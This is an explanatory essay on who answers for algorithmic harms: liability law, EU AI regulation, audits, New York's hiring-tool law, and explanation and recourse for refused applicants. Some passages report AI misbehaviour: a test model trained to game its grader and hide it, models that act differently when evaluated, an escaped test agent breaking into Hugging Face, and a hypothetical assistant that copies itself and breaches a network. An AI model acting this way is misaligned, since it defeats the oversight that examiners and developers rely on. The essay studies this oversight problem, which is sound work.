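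According to Van Detta's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026), the change was slow even in New York, where the intermediate appeal courts hindered the new rule as often as they helped it. In Britain the turning point was the House of Lords' decision in *M'Alister or Donoghue (Pauper) v Stevenson* (1932). May Donoghue said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposed snail in it. A friend had bought the bottle, so she had no contract to sue on. Lord Atkin reasoned that everybody must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbours, meaning in law anyone "so closely and directly affected by my act" that I ought to have them in mind. He called this a "restricted reply" to the question of who one's neighbour is, because the law cannot give a remedy to everyone hurt by a careless act.

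MacPherson and Donoghue had both used the product. In a 1969 case about a car, California's Supreme Court went further and extended strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to bystanders. It did so, according to *Shepard v. Superior Court*, because their injuries were "a perfectly foreseeable risk of the maker's enterprise". A pedestrian hit by a driverless car is in the same position.

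These precedents help the loan applicant less because her loss is financial. Cardozo himself refused to extend the duty that far in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), a case about accountants. EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors* quotes his concern that accountants liable for every honest blunder could owe money "for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". This concern is reasonable for auditors, who cannot know who will read a set of accounts, but it is weaker for a bank, which knows each applicant's name and the size of the loan she wants. Still, for purely financial harm, the third premise is a moral claim that courts have only partly accepted.

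### Many hands

Someone with a good claim still has to work out whom to make it against. So many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum identified this problem in computing in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability, and she returned to all four with Cooper and colleagues.

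Many people contribute to a machine-learning system at every stage. One team defines the task and collects the data, another chooses and trains the model, and others test, install and monitor it. Many developers also start from a model that another company has trained, which is also the work of many people. Bias might enter through the first dataset and grow when somebody later picks a model for its average accuracy. Cooper and colleagues think such harms are difficult but not impossible to trace.

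The second barrier is the habit of treating errors as unavoidable "bugs". Machine learning makes this excuse more believable, because every useful model makes some mistakes. If developers promise that a model will classify 94 per cent of skin images correctly, and it does, they can say the model performed as expected even when it misses a tumour. But people chose to use a model with that error rate, and they can be asked to justify that choice.

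The third barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The fourth is ownership without liability, as when a company protects its model as a trade secret but disclaims responsibility for what the model does. A company can also switch excuses. If a critic doesn't accept "it was a bug" as an excuse for a wrong answer, the company can reply that its overall error rate is within the promised range.

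### One wrong refusal, four firms

Suppose a loan applicant's true risk of default is about 6 per cent, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 10 per cent. A data broker has attached a stranger's unpaid debt to her file because the two share a name and once lived in the same street. The debt raises her estimated risk to 14 per cent, so the bank refuses her.

| Firm | What it did | What it knows | What it controls |
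|---|---|---|---|
| Data broker | Added the debt, marking the match as 70 per cent certain | How it matched the records, but not that a bank refused her | The record |
| Model provider | Built a model that penalises unpaid debts, and warned against using matches below 90 per cent | How much the debt counts, but nothing about her | The model and its instructions |
| Software vendor | Dropped the broker's certainty mark when passing the file to the model | Which data reached the model | The connection between them |
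| Bank | Refused her automatically, since its staff review only scores between 10 and 12 per cent | Her application and her score, but not that the match was doubtful | The cut-off, the reviews and the choice of suppliers |

Each firm can blame another. The broker noted its doubt, the model provider gave a warning, the vendor only moved data, and the bank relied on specialists. None of them had all the information needed to see that the refusal was wrong. The applicant knows that the debt isn't hers, but she has never heard of three of the firms.

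The bank should be the first to answer to the applicant, because it is the only firm she can find, it made the decision, and it can require its suppliers by contract to keep records and hand them over. Cardozo's ruling in MacPherson v. Buick supports this, since Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer but could not leave MacPherson to pursue that manufacturer instead. The bank can then recover its costs from whichever supplier was at fault. But its explanation to the applicant must name the broker, because the next lender will receive the same false debt record.

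Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with many hands. It can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head, any member for everything the organisation did, or each individual for their own part. Starting with the organisation spares the applicant from having to find out who did what inside it, which she could not do. Judging individuals by their own contribution assigns blame more fairly, since the clerk who loaded the broker's file did not design the matching rule.

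Cooper and colleagues would add strict liability for a range of harms that many people contribute to, and place it on those best able to prevent them. This would shift the loss caused by an error from the applicant, who had no means of preventing it, to a firm that did. It might also lead the bank to lend to people who cannot repay, or to collect more data on everyone.

AI agents make the chain of responsibility harder to follow. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, and together they connect his house to a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist. The paper proposes a new type of company, run by AI agents but owned by identifiable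 people, with a digital certificate attached to every action it takes. This would give the contractor somebody to approach, but it would not guarantee that the owners were at fault or that the company could pay.

### Do harms return to the company as costs?

Market pressure may not give the bank enough reason to take care. Wrong refusals lose it good customers, and scandals lose it more, but the bank never finds out which of the people it refused would have repaid. Third parties aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

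Company reporting provides a test of this defence. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. This standard is called financial materiality. Its supporters argue that it also leads companies to disclose harms to outsiders, because such harms eventually cost the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. Impact materiality instead requires a company to report risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks never cost the company money. Double materiality requires companies to report both kinds of risk.

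*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) draws on 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, a company had filed reports both before and after the incident, so the researchers could check whether it had disclosed that type of risk.

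| | Disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half the incidents were of a type the company never disclosed. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk in their filings for 67 per cent of system failures, such as security flaws, false answers and unreliable performance. They did so for 2 per cent of harms to society (4 of 169 incidents), which include disinformation and surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable information, and concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed the first type of risk in its filings but not the second.

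Discrimination and privacy fell in between, with filings covering fewer than half the incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this is because an identifiable victim can complain or sue, whereas damage to public debate rarely gives any one person a claim. Companies were also more likely to have disclosed the risk in advance when they provided the system (58 per cent of incidents) than when they only deployed it (24 per cent), as a bank does when it uses a model bought from another company.

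Disclosure has grown quickly, with the undisclosed share falling from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. For harms to society, however, it was still 96 per cent from 2024 onwards. Incidents seem to have prompted little of the growth. Only 6 per cent of the times a company began disclosing a risk type came within a year of a similar incident of its own, and most came after ChatGPT's release, when many companies added AI warnings at about the same time. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

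The gap in disclosure between system failures and harms to society is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed 29 per cent of the harms to society in advance, compared with 1 per cent in the real data. The size of the gap depends on how broad the risk categories are. With seven types instead of 24, the undisclosed share of harms to society drops from 98 to 58 per cent, because a warning about chatbot errors then counts as a warning about damage to the news. The undisclosed share of system failures stays at 33 per cent.

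The figures have other limits. The databases rely on the press, and the study leaves out companies that do not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. A match shows only that a filing named the type of risk, often in one vague sentence, so the true coverage is probably lower. Failing to disclose a risk does not necessarily break the law, since one incident may be too small to matter to investors in a very large company. The study also examined only filings, so it may have missed costs that companies incurred from these harms but did not report.

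Even so, the results suggest that harm to outsiders does not reliably come back to the company. They also show the limits of relying on investors to hold companies accountable. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving unsafe or faulty systems, the relevant passages mentioned harm only to the company. Allmendinger and colleagues recommend double materiality, or public authorities that can fine companies for harming outsiders. Reporting can change conduct when it covers harm to the people affected. They cite a study in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

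### What existing law gives an injured stranger

The view that existing law is enough, even if markets fail, is becoming more plausible for physical injury in the EU. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must adopt it into national law by that date. The 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier products.

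A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer, even if they neither bought nor used it. They must prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive settles a long dispute by stating that software, including AI systems, is a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and a court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale.

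The directive also addresses the problem of many hands. If several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by blaming a component supplier. Once the victim has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that it is likely.

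A pedestrian injured by a driverless car therefore has a good claim to compensation. A schoolgirl who develops a medically recognised psychological illness because of a fake picture may have one too, if she can show that the app was defective. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but its preamble excludes claims based only on financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy, so the refused applicant has no claim under it. It also holds manufacturers liable rather than deployers, so a bank that bought its model would normally fall outside it.

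A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped her. The European Commission put it forward in September 2022, and it covered fault-based claims, including claims against deployers. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

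The applicant's claim for ordinary negligence therefore depends on national law. French law allows compensation for any type of damage caused by someone's fault, whereas the main German rule protects interests such as health and property but generally doesn't cover purely financial loss. In either country she may have to prove which of the four firms was careless and that its carelessness led to the refusal. She can still sue under the GDPR or discrimination law if the facts support such a claim. The withdrawn directive would have made it easier for her to prove a claim that national law already recognised, but would not have given her a new right to compensation.

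### Too many forums

Adding forums to fill these gaps can create conflicting demands. Bovens describes a "problem of many eyes", in which an organisation answers to political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums that each want different information and apply different standards. A financial supervisor may tell the bank to lend more cautiously while a consumer group criticises it for refusing too many people. A data protection authority may want it to hold less personal data, while a court hearing a discrimination claim wants figures by ethnicity. Staff can spend their time on reports and choose whatever decision is easiest to defend.

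The objection is a good reason to limit the number of forums, but not the number of people who can expect an answer. One ombudsman can hear thousands of applicants, and the ombudsman, a court and a regulator can all use the same well-kept record of a refusal. If the standards conflict, legislators have to choose between them, because the bank cannot satisfy both.

A forum's powers also matter. Bovens doubts that public panels and interest groups provide full accountability, because many of them can neither judge an organisation nor impose consequences. Another such panel would give the bank more work without helping the applicant much. She needs a body that can make the bank, the vendor and the broker produce their records, and can order somebody to correct the false debt.

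## Regulators and other outside examiners

When a bank refuses an applicant, she cannot read its files or run its model, but an outside examiner can sometimes do both for her. Examiners range from financial supervisors that can fine the bank to students who send made-up applications through its website.

### Does a regulator have a stake of its own?

Tomsett and colleagues list the examiner alongside the operator and the decision subject, which suggests that a regulator is one more party with needs. It needs evidence that will hold up in court, rules clear enough to apply to every bank, and a good reputation, because a minister who loses faith in it can cut its budget. Alternatively, a regulator can be seen as a trustee. On this view, legislators gave it powers to use for people who cannot examine the system themselves, and its own needs matter only because it cannot help those people without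 evidence and money.

*SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on governing machine learning, calls the regulator a "trusted arbitrator" but also describes governance as a game in which owners, end users and regulators each pursue their own objectives. In this Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the others respond. For example, a regulator sets a standard and a bank builds the most profitable model that meets it. The end users include hospital patients and people applying for benefits. There is no separate player for someone who is scored by the system without using it, so that person's interests count only if the regulator adopts them.

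Both views usually predict the same conduct, since a regulator gains its reputation by catching breaches. They can differ when the regulator settles a case. Suppose a faulty matching rule put strangers' debts on 5,000 applicants' files, and the bank rejected all of them. A lawsuit would take four years. The bank offers to pay 10 million euros to the treasury and replace the rule within a month, provided that it admits no wrongdoing and the investigation file stays confidential. The applicants object because they would get no money and could not use the file in their own claims.

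A regulator concerned with its own record would accept a settlement because it is a certain win. But a regulator acting as a trustee for applicants might accept too, because a quick correction helps next year's applicants. Past and future applicants want different things, so the victims' objection doesn't prove that the regulator has betrayed them. Keeping the file closed is harder to defend, because it spares the bank some lawsuits and does nothing for future applicants. A trustee should refuse that term unless it can tell the victims what they got in exchange.

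Courts give regulators wide discretion in how they enforce the law. In 2011 US judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve a $285 million settlement between the US securities regulator and Citigroup, because without proven or admitted facts he could not tell whether it served the public. An appeals court overturned his decision in 2014, holding that he had demanded too much. In *TR v Land Hessen* (2024), a savings bank's employee had looked up a customer's data without permission, and the customer wanted the data protection authority to fine the bank. The CJEU held that an authority need not fine or otherwise correct a company for every breach, for instance if the company has already taken the necessary steps.

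The trustee view better describes what a regulator ought to do, while the other view helps predict what it will do under pressure. A legislature that took both seriously would require regulators to publish their reasons for settling and to let victims see the evidence.

### Who appoints examiners, and what they can demand

| Examiner | Who appoints it | What it can demand | Whom it reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
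| Market surveillance authority | The state, under the AI Act | Documents, datasets and, as a last resort, source code | The European Commission and national authorities |
| Data protection authority | The state, which must keep it independent | Any personal data and information it needs, and entry to premises | Parliament, government and the public |
| Equality body | The state, under discrimination law | Documents that the AI Act requires; other powers vary by country | Usually parliament or government, and the public |
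| Court | The state appoints its judges | Evidence relevant to the case before it | The parties, usually in public |
| Hired auditor | The company that pays for the audit | Whatever the contract allows | Its client |
| Researcher | A university or funder, or nobody | Usually nothing | Other researchers and the public |
| Journalist | An editor, or nobody | Public records, where the law opens them | Readers |

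A court has strong powers but must wait for someone to sue. A hired auditor may see more of the model than any official does, but the client can often decide whether anyone else reads the report. Researchers and journalists can choose their own subject and publish what they find, though a company can usually refuse them access.

Examiners with weak powers sometimes learn more than a court. COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) recounts that in *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court could not verify the tool's secret method. The court let judges keep using COMPAS, but only with written warnings and never as the deciding factor. Journalists at ProPublica used a public-records request to get the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in a Florida county, then compared the scores with later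 arrests. They found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. They could measure this because they had outcomes for a whole population, whereas the court was considering one man's sentence.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lets researchers vetted by a national authority request data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission has now designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. Vetted researchers should therefore also be able to get data about a language model that millions of people use.

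### Powers under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, national authorities supervise most AI systems, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that the national authorities can monitor systems remotely and inspect providers' documentation, datasets and source code. They can also require corrections and impose penalties.

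The EU AI Act sets a higher threshold for access to source code than for access to documents and data. Under Article 74, an authority that requests a high-risk system's code must give its reasons. It must need the code to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must first have exhausted tests based on the documents and data, or found them insufficient. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor.

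Article 77 of the EU AI Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documentation the Act requires if they need it for their work. If the documentation isn't enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. An equality body that suspects a hiring tool is discriminatory can therefore request a test even if it has no engineers of its own.

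Most of this is still unused for high-risk systems, because the duties to create the documentation begin only in December 2027. Authorities also lack agreed technical standards to measure systems against. According to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, the first harmonised standard, on providers' quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in preparation. An authority can therefore ask whether a credit model is accurate enough, but it has no official standard for how accurate the model must be.

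The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

#### How many countries have an authority?

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. As of 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, nine of the 27 states had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify products. Twelve had named only one or had a proposal pending, and six had named neither. All 27 had listed their fundamental rights bodies, ranging from one each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain.

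Other counts differ. The Commission's list of national contact points contains eight countries, three of which still await a final national decision. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* says every state complied, presumably because it counts existing product-safety regulators that will check AI in lifts or toys. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers the July 2026 amendment, says several states had yet to appoint authorities for certain AI systems.

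Even the nine are uncertain. They include Denmark, where a law naming the Agency for Digital Government took effect in August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had no national supervisor. The law may cover only some of the Act's rules. About a third of states had a complete set of authorities in mid-2026, and some of the others, such as Poland, were close to passing a law. Article 70, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 70 AI Act*, also requires that authorities have adequate staff, money and equipment, which a list of names does not show.

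### Four levels of access

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for giving examiners more than "black-box" access, which only lets them send inputs and read outputs. "White-box" access adds the model's internals, such as its parameters. Casper and colleagues call information about how the company built and deployed the system "outside-the-box". The table divides this information into training data and other records.

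| Access | What it can reveal at the bank | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether changing a postcode changes the score | Faults on applications nobody tried, and the reasons for a score |
| Model internals | Which inputs carry weight, and where the model is likely to fail | Whether the bank obtained its data lawfully or staff follow the score |
| Training data | Missing groups, wrong labels, data that should not be there | What the finished model learned from it |
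| Records and staff | The cut-off, overrides, complaints, and what managers knew | Faults that nobody at the bank noticed |

Queries are an easy and quite effective way to answer simple questions. For example, an examiner can send two applications that differ only in the postcode and compare the scores. Rare faults are much harder to find. If the model goes wrong on one application in 1,000, an examiner who tries 500 at random has a 61 per cent chance of missing the fault (0.999⁵⁰⁰). She would need to try about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. If she has the model's parameters, she can calculate which changes to an application would move the score most, and use this to search for failures instead of testing at random.

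A company can also treat an examiner differently from its customers. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers working with West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. An examiner could check the bank in a similar way by applying unannounced through the ordinary website and comparing the results with those the bank supplied.

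In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether deeper access helps examiners. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the software that grades a model's answers, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its parameters and training data all found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The experiment involved only one model and four teams. Because the fourth team lacked both the parameters and the training data, the result does not show which mattered more.

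Rost doubts that deeper access will be enough for examining the most advanced models. He rates six governance arrangements, from those for sentencing tools to AI companies' voluntary commitments. COMPAS, a sentencing tool, is opaque only because its maker keeps it secret, so forced disclosure would mostly solve the problem. Recent advanced models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that access to their parameters and training logs does not resolve this. An ordinary credit model is closer to COMPAS than to these models. Rost acknowledges that his ratings are one person's judgement, and that the arrangements for the most capable systems may rate poorly simply because they are voluntary.

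The US Food and Drug Administration is a strong example of accountability. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices with AI. It reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, collects reports of harm afterwards, and can order a recall. This combination matters more than any single level of access, because reports of harm can reveal a fault that the first review missed.

In the Dutch childcare benefits case, examiners needed records most of all. Querying the model would have shown them that it used nationality, but not that its scores came without reasons or that the repayment rule was all-or-nothing.

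### An audit calculation

Many audits of hiring tools rely on a single number, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 120 of 200 men and 42 of 100 women, the selection rates are 60% and 42%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.70.

- Men's selection rate: 120 / 200 = 60 per cent
- Women's selection rate: 42 / 100 = 42 per cent
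- Impact ratio: 42 / 60 = 0.70

US federal employment guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate for one group that is less than 0.8 times the highest group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. A ratio of 0.70 is a reason to investigate, and a tool with a ratio above 0.8 may still be unlawful.

The ratio does not account for chance. In this example, the gap of 18 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 50 men and 50 women, the same rates would produce a gap of only 1.8 standard errors, which is much weaker evidence. Conversely, a tool that passes 60 per cent of 10,000 men and 49 per cent of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.82, which is above the threshold, although 1,100 more women would have passed at the men's rate.

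The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks the right people. Choosing at random gives an expected ratio of 1. A tool also scores 1 if it selects equal proportions of men and women but chooses qualified men and unqualified women, so that qualified women lose their chance.

An audit's result can depend on whether the auditor counts acceptances or refusals. If a fraud check clears 99 per cent of one group and 95 per cent of another, the impact ratio is 0.96, which is close to parity. But the check blocks payments from 1 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second, a rate five times as high.

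Pooling data from several employers can hide a large disparity at one of them. Suppose one employer screens 900 men and 900 women with a tool and passes 60 per cent of the men and 57 per cent of the women. Another screens 100 of each and passes 60 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.89 for the two employers combined, but 0.33 for the second alone. These ratios also leave out people who never applied, perhaps because the advertisement did not reach them.

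### New York City's audit law

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, requires an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, ethnicity and combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit, and notes that applicants can ask for another method of assessment.

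The law sets no minimum score, so an employer whose tool scores 0.70 has complied once it publishes the figure, although discrimination law still applies to the employer. The idea was that applicants, journalists and regulators would act on what employers published.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports (4.6 per cent) and 13 notices to applicants (3.3 per cent). The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and under the city's rules a tool meets that test only if its score outweighs every other factor or overrules human conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses a tool the law doesn't cover, or uses no tool at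 all. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one possible breach. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called the enforcement "ineffective".

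The agency had particular trouble when an employer did not disclose that it used AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The agency received only two complaints in two years, and when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters did not reach the right place. Many applicants had little chance to complain because they did not know that software had screened them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

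Nobody has proved the 17 possible breaches in court, and 32 companies are a small sample. Still, two teams checked the same companies under the same law and got very different results, so the problem was at least partly in the checking. A simple fix would be to require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses such a tool. At present, an employer that says nothing may or may not be using one. A false declaration would be a breach, which an inspector could prove from the company's software invoices.

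### Too few staff, or too close to the industry

A regulator may find nothing because it is unable to look or because it prefers not to. The second problem is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic statement of the idea, that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A firm has a lot at stake in each rule and will spend heavily to influence it, while each member of the public has too little at stake to object. Capture can happen without bribes, since officials may hope for a job in the industry or depend on companies to explain the technology to them.

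The problem in New York looks more like a lack of skill and effort than capture. The agency mostly failed to recognise breaches, whereas a captured agency would be more likely to recognise them and do nothing. But the two problems can reinforce each other, because an office with few experts has to rely more on the companies for information.

The AI Office faces this risk. Its unit for evaluating advanced models had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan, and about 40 in the autumn, according to a *New York Times* report that Uuk summarises. In July 2026, an escaped OpenAI test agent broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. Besides staff numbers, the Act itself was an obstacle, because it generally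 exempts testing before a model's release.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. In an open letter, which Uuk also summarises, three civil society groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, such as how much computing power a company used. This seems the right priority, because a power to demand documents achieves little if nobody on the staff can tell whether they are true.

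Auditors have a conflict of interest when the companies they examine choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, where industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the plants in the study, the environmental regulator assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. Bias audits could work the same way, with employers paying into a fund and the city choosing the auditor. The gain might be smaller, because it is harder to decide whether a hiring tool is fair than to measure smoke, but the auditors have the same incentive to please their clients.

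### Examining a system without exposing people in its data

An examiner with better access to the bank's system can also see more about its customers. Calculating an impact ratio by ethnicity requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity, which the bank may have avoided recording to protect their privacy. Training data can include records of earlier borrowers' debts and illnesses, and those borrowers never agreed to let an auditor read them. If the auditor keeps a copy of the data, that copy could also be stolen.

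Removing names is often not enough, since a birth date, a postcode and an occupation together can identify someone. Differential privacy protects people better in published figures, but it can make the figures for small groups unreliable. For example, the hiring tool passed 42 women, and at ε = 0.1 the usual method would add noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to that count. The published figure could easily be 28 or 56, which would put the impact ratio at 0.47 or 0.93 even if the men's rate were known exactly. With 10,000 women, the same noise would change the ratio only in the third decimal place. The people whom an audit most needs to protect are often in small groups, so the audit should not depend on noisy figures alone.

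A secure research environment suits those cases better. The bank's data stays where it is, the examiner sends in a program, and a supervisor checks that only totals come out. Ethnicity data can stay with a separate body, such as a statistics office, which links it to the bank's decisions for the length of the audit. The examiner then gets an exact ratio without seeing anybody's record. But the bank prepares the data and could leave out awkward cases, so the examiner needs the right to compare a random sample with the original files.

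Cryptography can reduce how much examiners have to trust the organizations they examine. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A bank could prove that a ratio of 0.85 came from a particular model and dataset while keeping both secret. It would have to commit to the model in advance so that the examiner could check that the same model scores real applicants. The proof would not show that the bank had assembled the dataset honestly, and the calculations still take a lot of computing power for large models.

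None of these methods works for the last level of access. To find out whether a loan officer ignored a customer's evidence, an inspector has to read the correspondence, including anything the customer wrote about her divorce or health. Limits on the inspector therefore have to protect the customer's privacy. The inspector should request only files relevant to the suspected breach, keep a record of what she opens, and face penalties for disclosing it.

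## Explanation, recourse and contestability

An examiner who finds a fault in a bank's model may get it fixed for later applicants, but an applicant the bank has already refused usually wants help with her own case. She may want to know why the bank refused her, what would get her accepted next time, or how to have the refusal overturned.

An explanation is information that helps a person understand why a decision came out as it did. Recourse is what she can change about her own situation to get a better decision next time. Contestability is the degree to which people can challenge a decision or system on stated grounds and get it changed. Each can exist without the other two:

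- An insurer tells a man of 70 that it refused him travel cover because of his age. He has an explanation, but he cannot get younger and the insurer hears no appeals.
- A lender promises to accept any refused applicant who finds a guarantor. She has recourse, but she doesn't know why the lender refused her or how to dispute it.
- A pupil asks an exam board to re-mark her final paper because she thinks the examiner missed a page. The board can raise her grade without ever explaining the original mark, and she cannot sit the exam again.

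### A score of 13

Suppose a bank halves an applicant's income in thousands, subtracts 2 for each missed payment, and lends to anyone who scores at least 14. An applicant who earns 30,000 and has one recorded missed payment falls just short:

30 / 2 − 2 × 1 = 13

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to her details that would have reversed the decision. Software looks for this change by altering the inputs until the decision changes. Here, either of two changes would be enough on its own. With an income of 32,000 she would score 14, and with no missed payment she would score 15.

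To find the smaller change, the software needs a common scale for income and missed payments. One method divides each change by the amount by which applicants typically differ. If applicants typically differ by 10,000 in income and by one missed payment, earning 2,000 more counts as a change of 0.2, and missing one fewer payment counts as a change of 1. The income change is smaller, so the bank tells her that it would have accepted her if she had earned 2,000 more.

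If a bank tells a rejected loan applicant how much more she would need to earn to be approved, it has given her recourse, which may be useful if she can work overtime. But it hasn't told her how to earn the money. If the bank's model also counted time with the same employer, moving to a better-paid job could lower her score.

Suppose the missed payment on the applicant's record belongs to a stranger with the same name. Her correct score is 15, so the bank should have accepted her. Earning 2,000 more would still get her accepted, but she would be working overtime to make up for somebody else's missed payment, and the false entry could count against her at the next lender. She needs to see the record so that she has grounds to contest the refusal.

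An error in the record does not always justify a different decision. If she earned 24,000, removing the false entry would raise her score from 10 to 12, and the bank would still refuse her. She could insist on a correction, but she would need other grounds to overturn the refusal.

### Grounds for a challenge

| Ground | Example | What the applicant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The missed payment is a stranger's | Her record, the source of each entry, and her score without the error |
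| Wrong prediction | The record is right, but the model misjudges people like her | How uncertain the prediction is, and how often the model errs on similar applicants |
| Unlawful or unjustified rule | The bank also deducts points for being a woman | The inputs, and her result when only that input changes |
| Ignored circumstances | She missed the payment because she was in hospital | A list of what the bank considered, and somebody who can weigh new evidence |

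Wrong data is the easiest ground for contesting a decision to prove, because a document such as a bank statement can show the error. A wrong prediction is much harder to prove, because a person who never gets the loan cannot show that she would have repaid it.

An accurate prediction can still rest on an unlawful rule. Sex helps to predict car accidents, but in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled out different insurance premiums for men and women. A driver who contests a premium based on sex does not have to show that the insurer's statistics are wrong.

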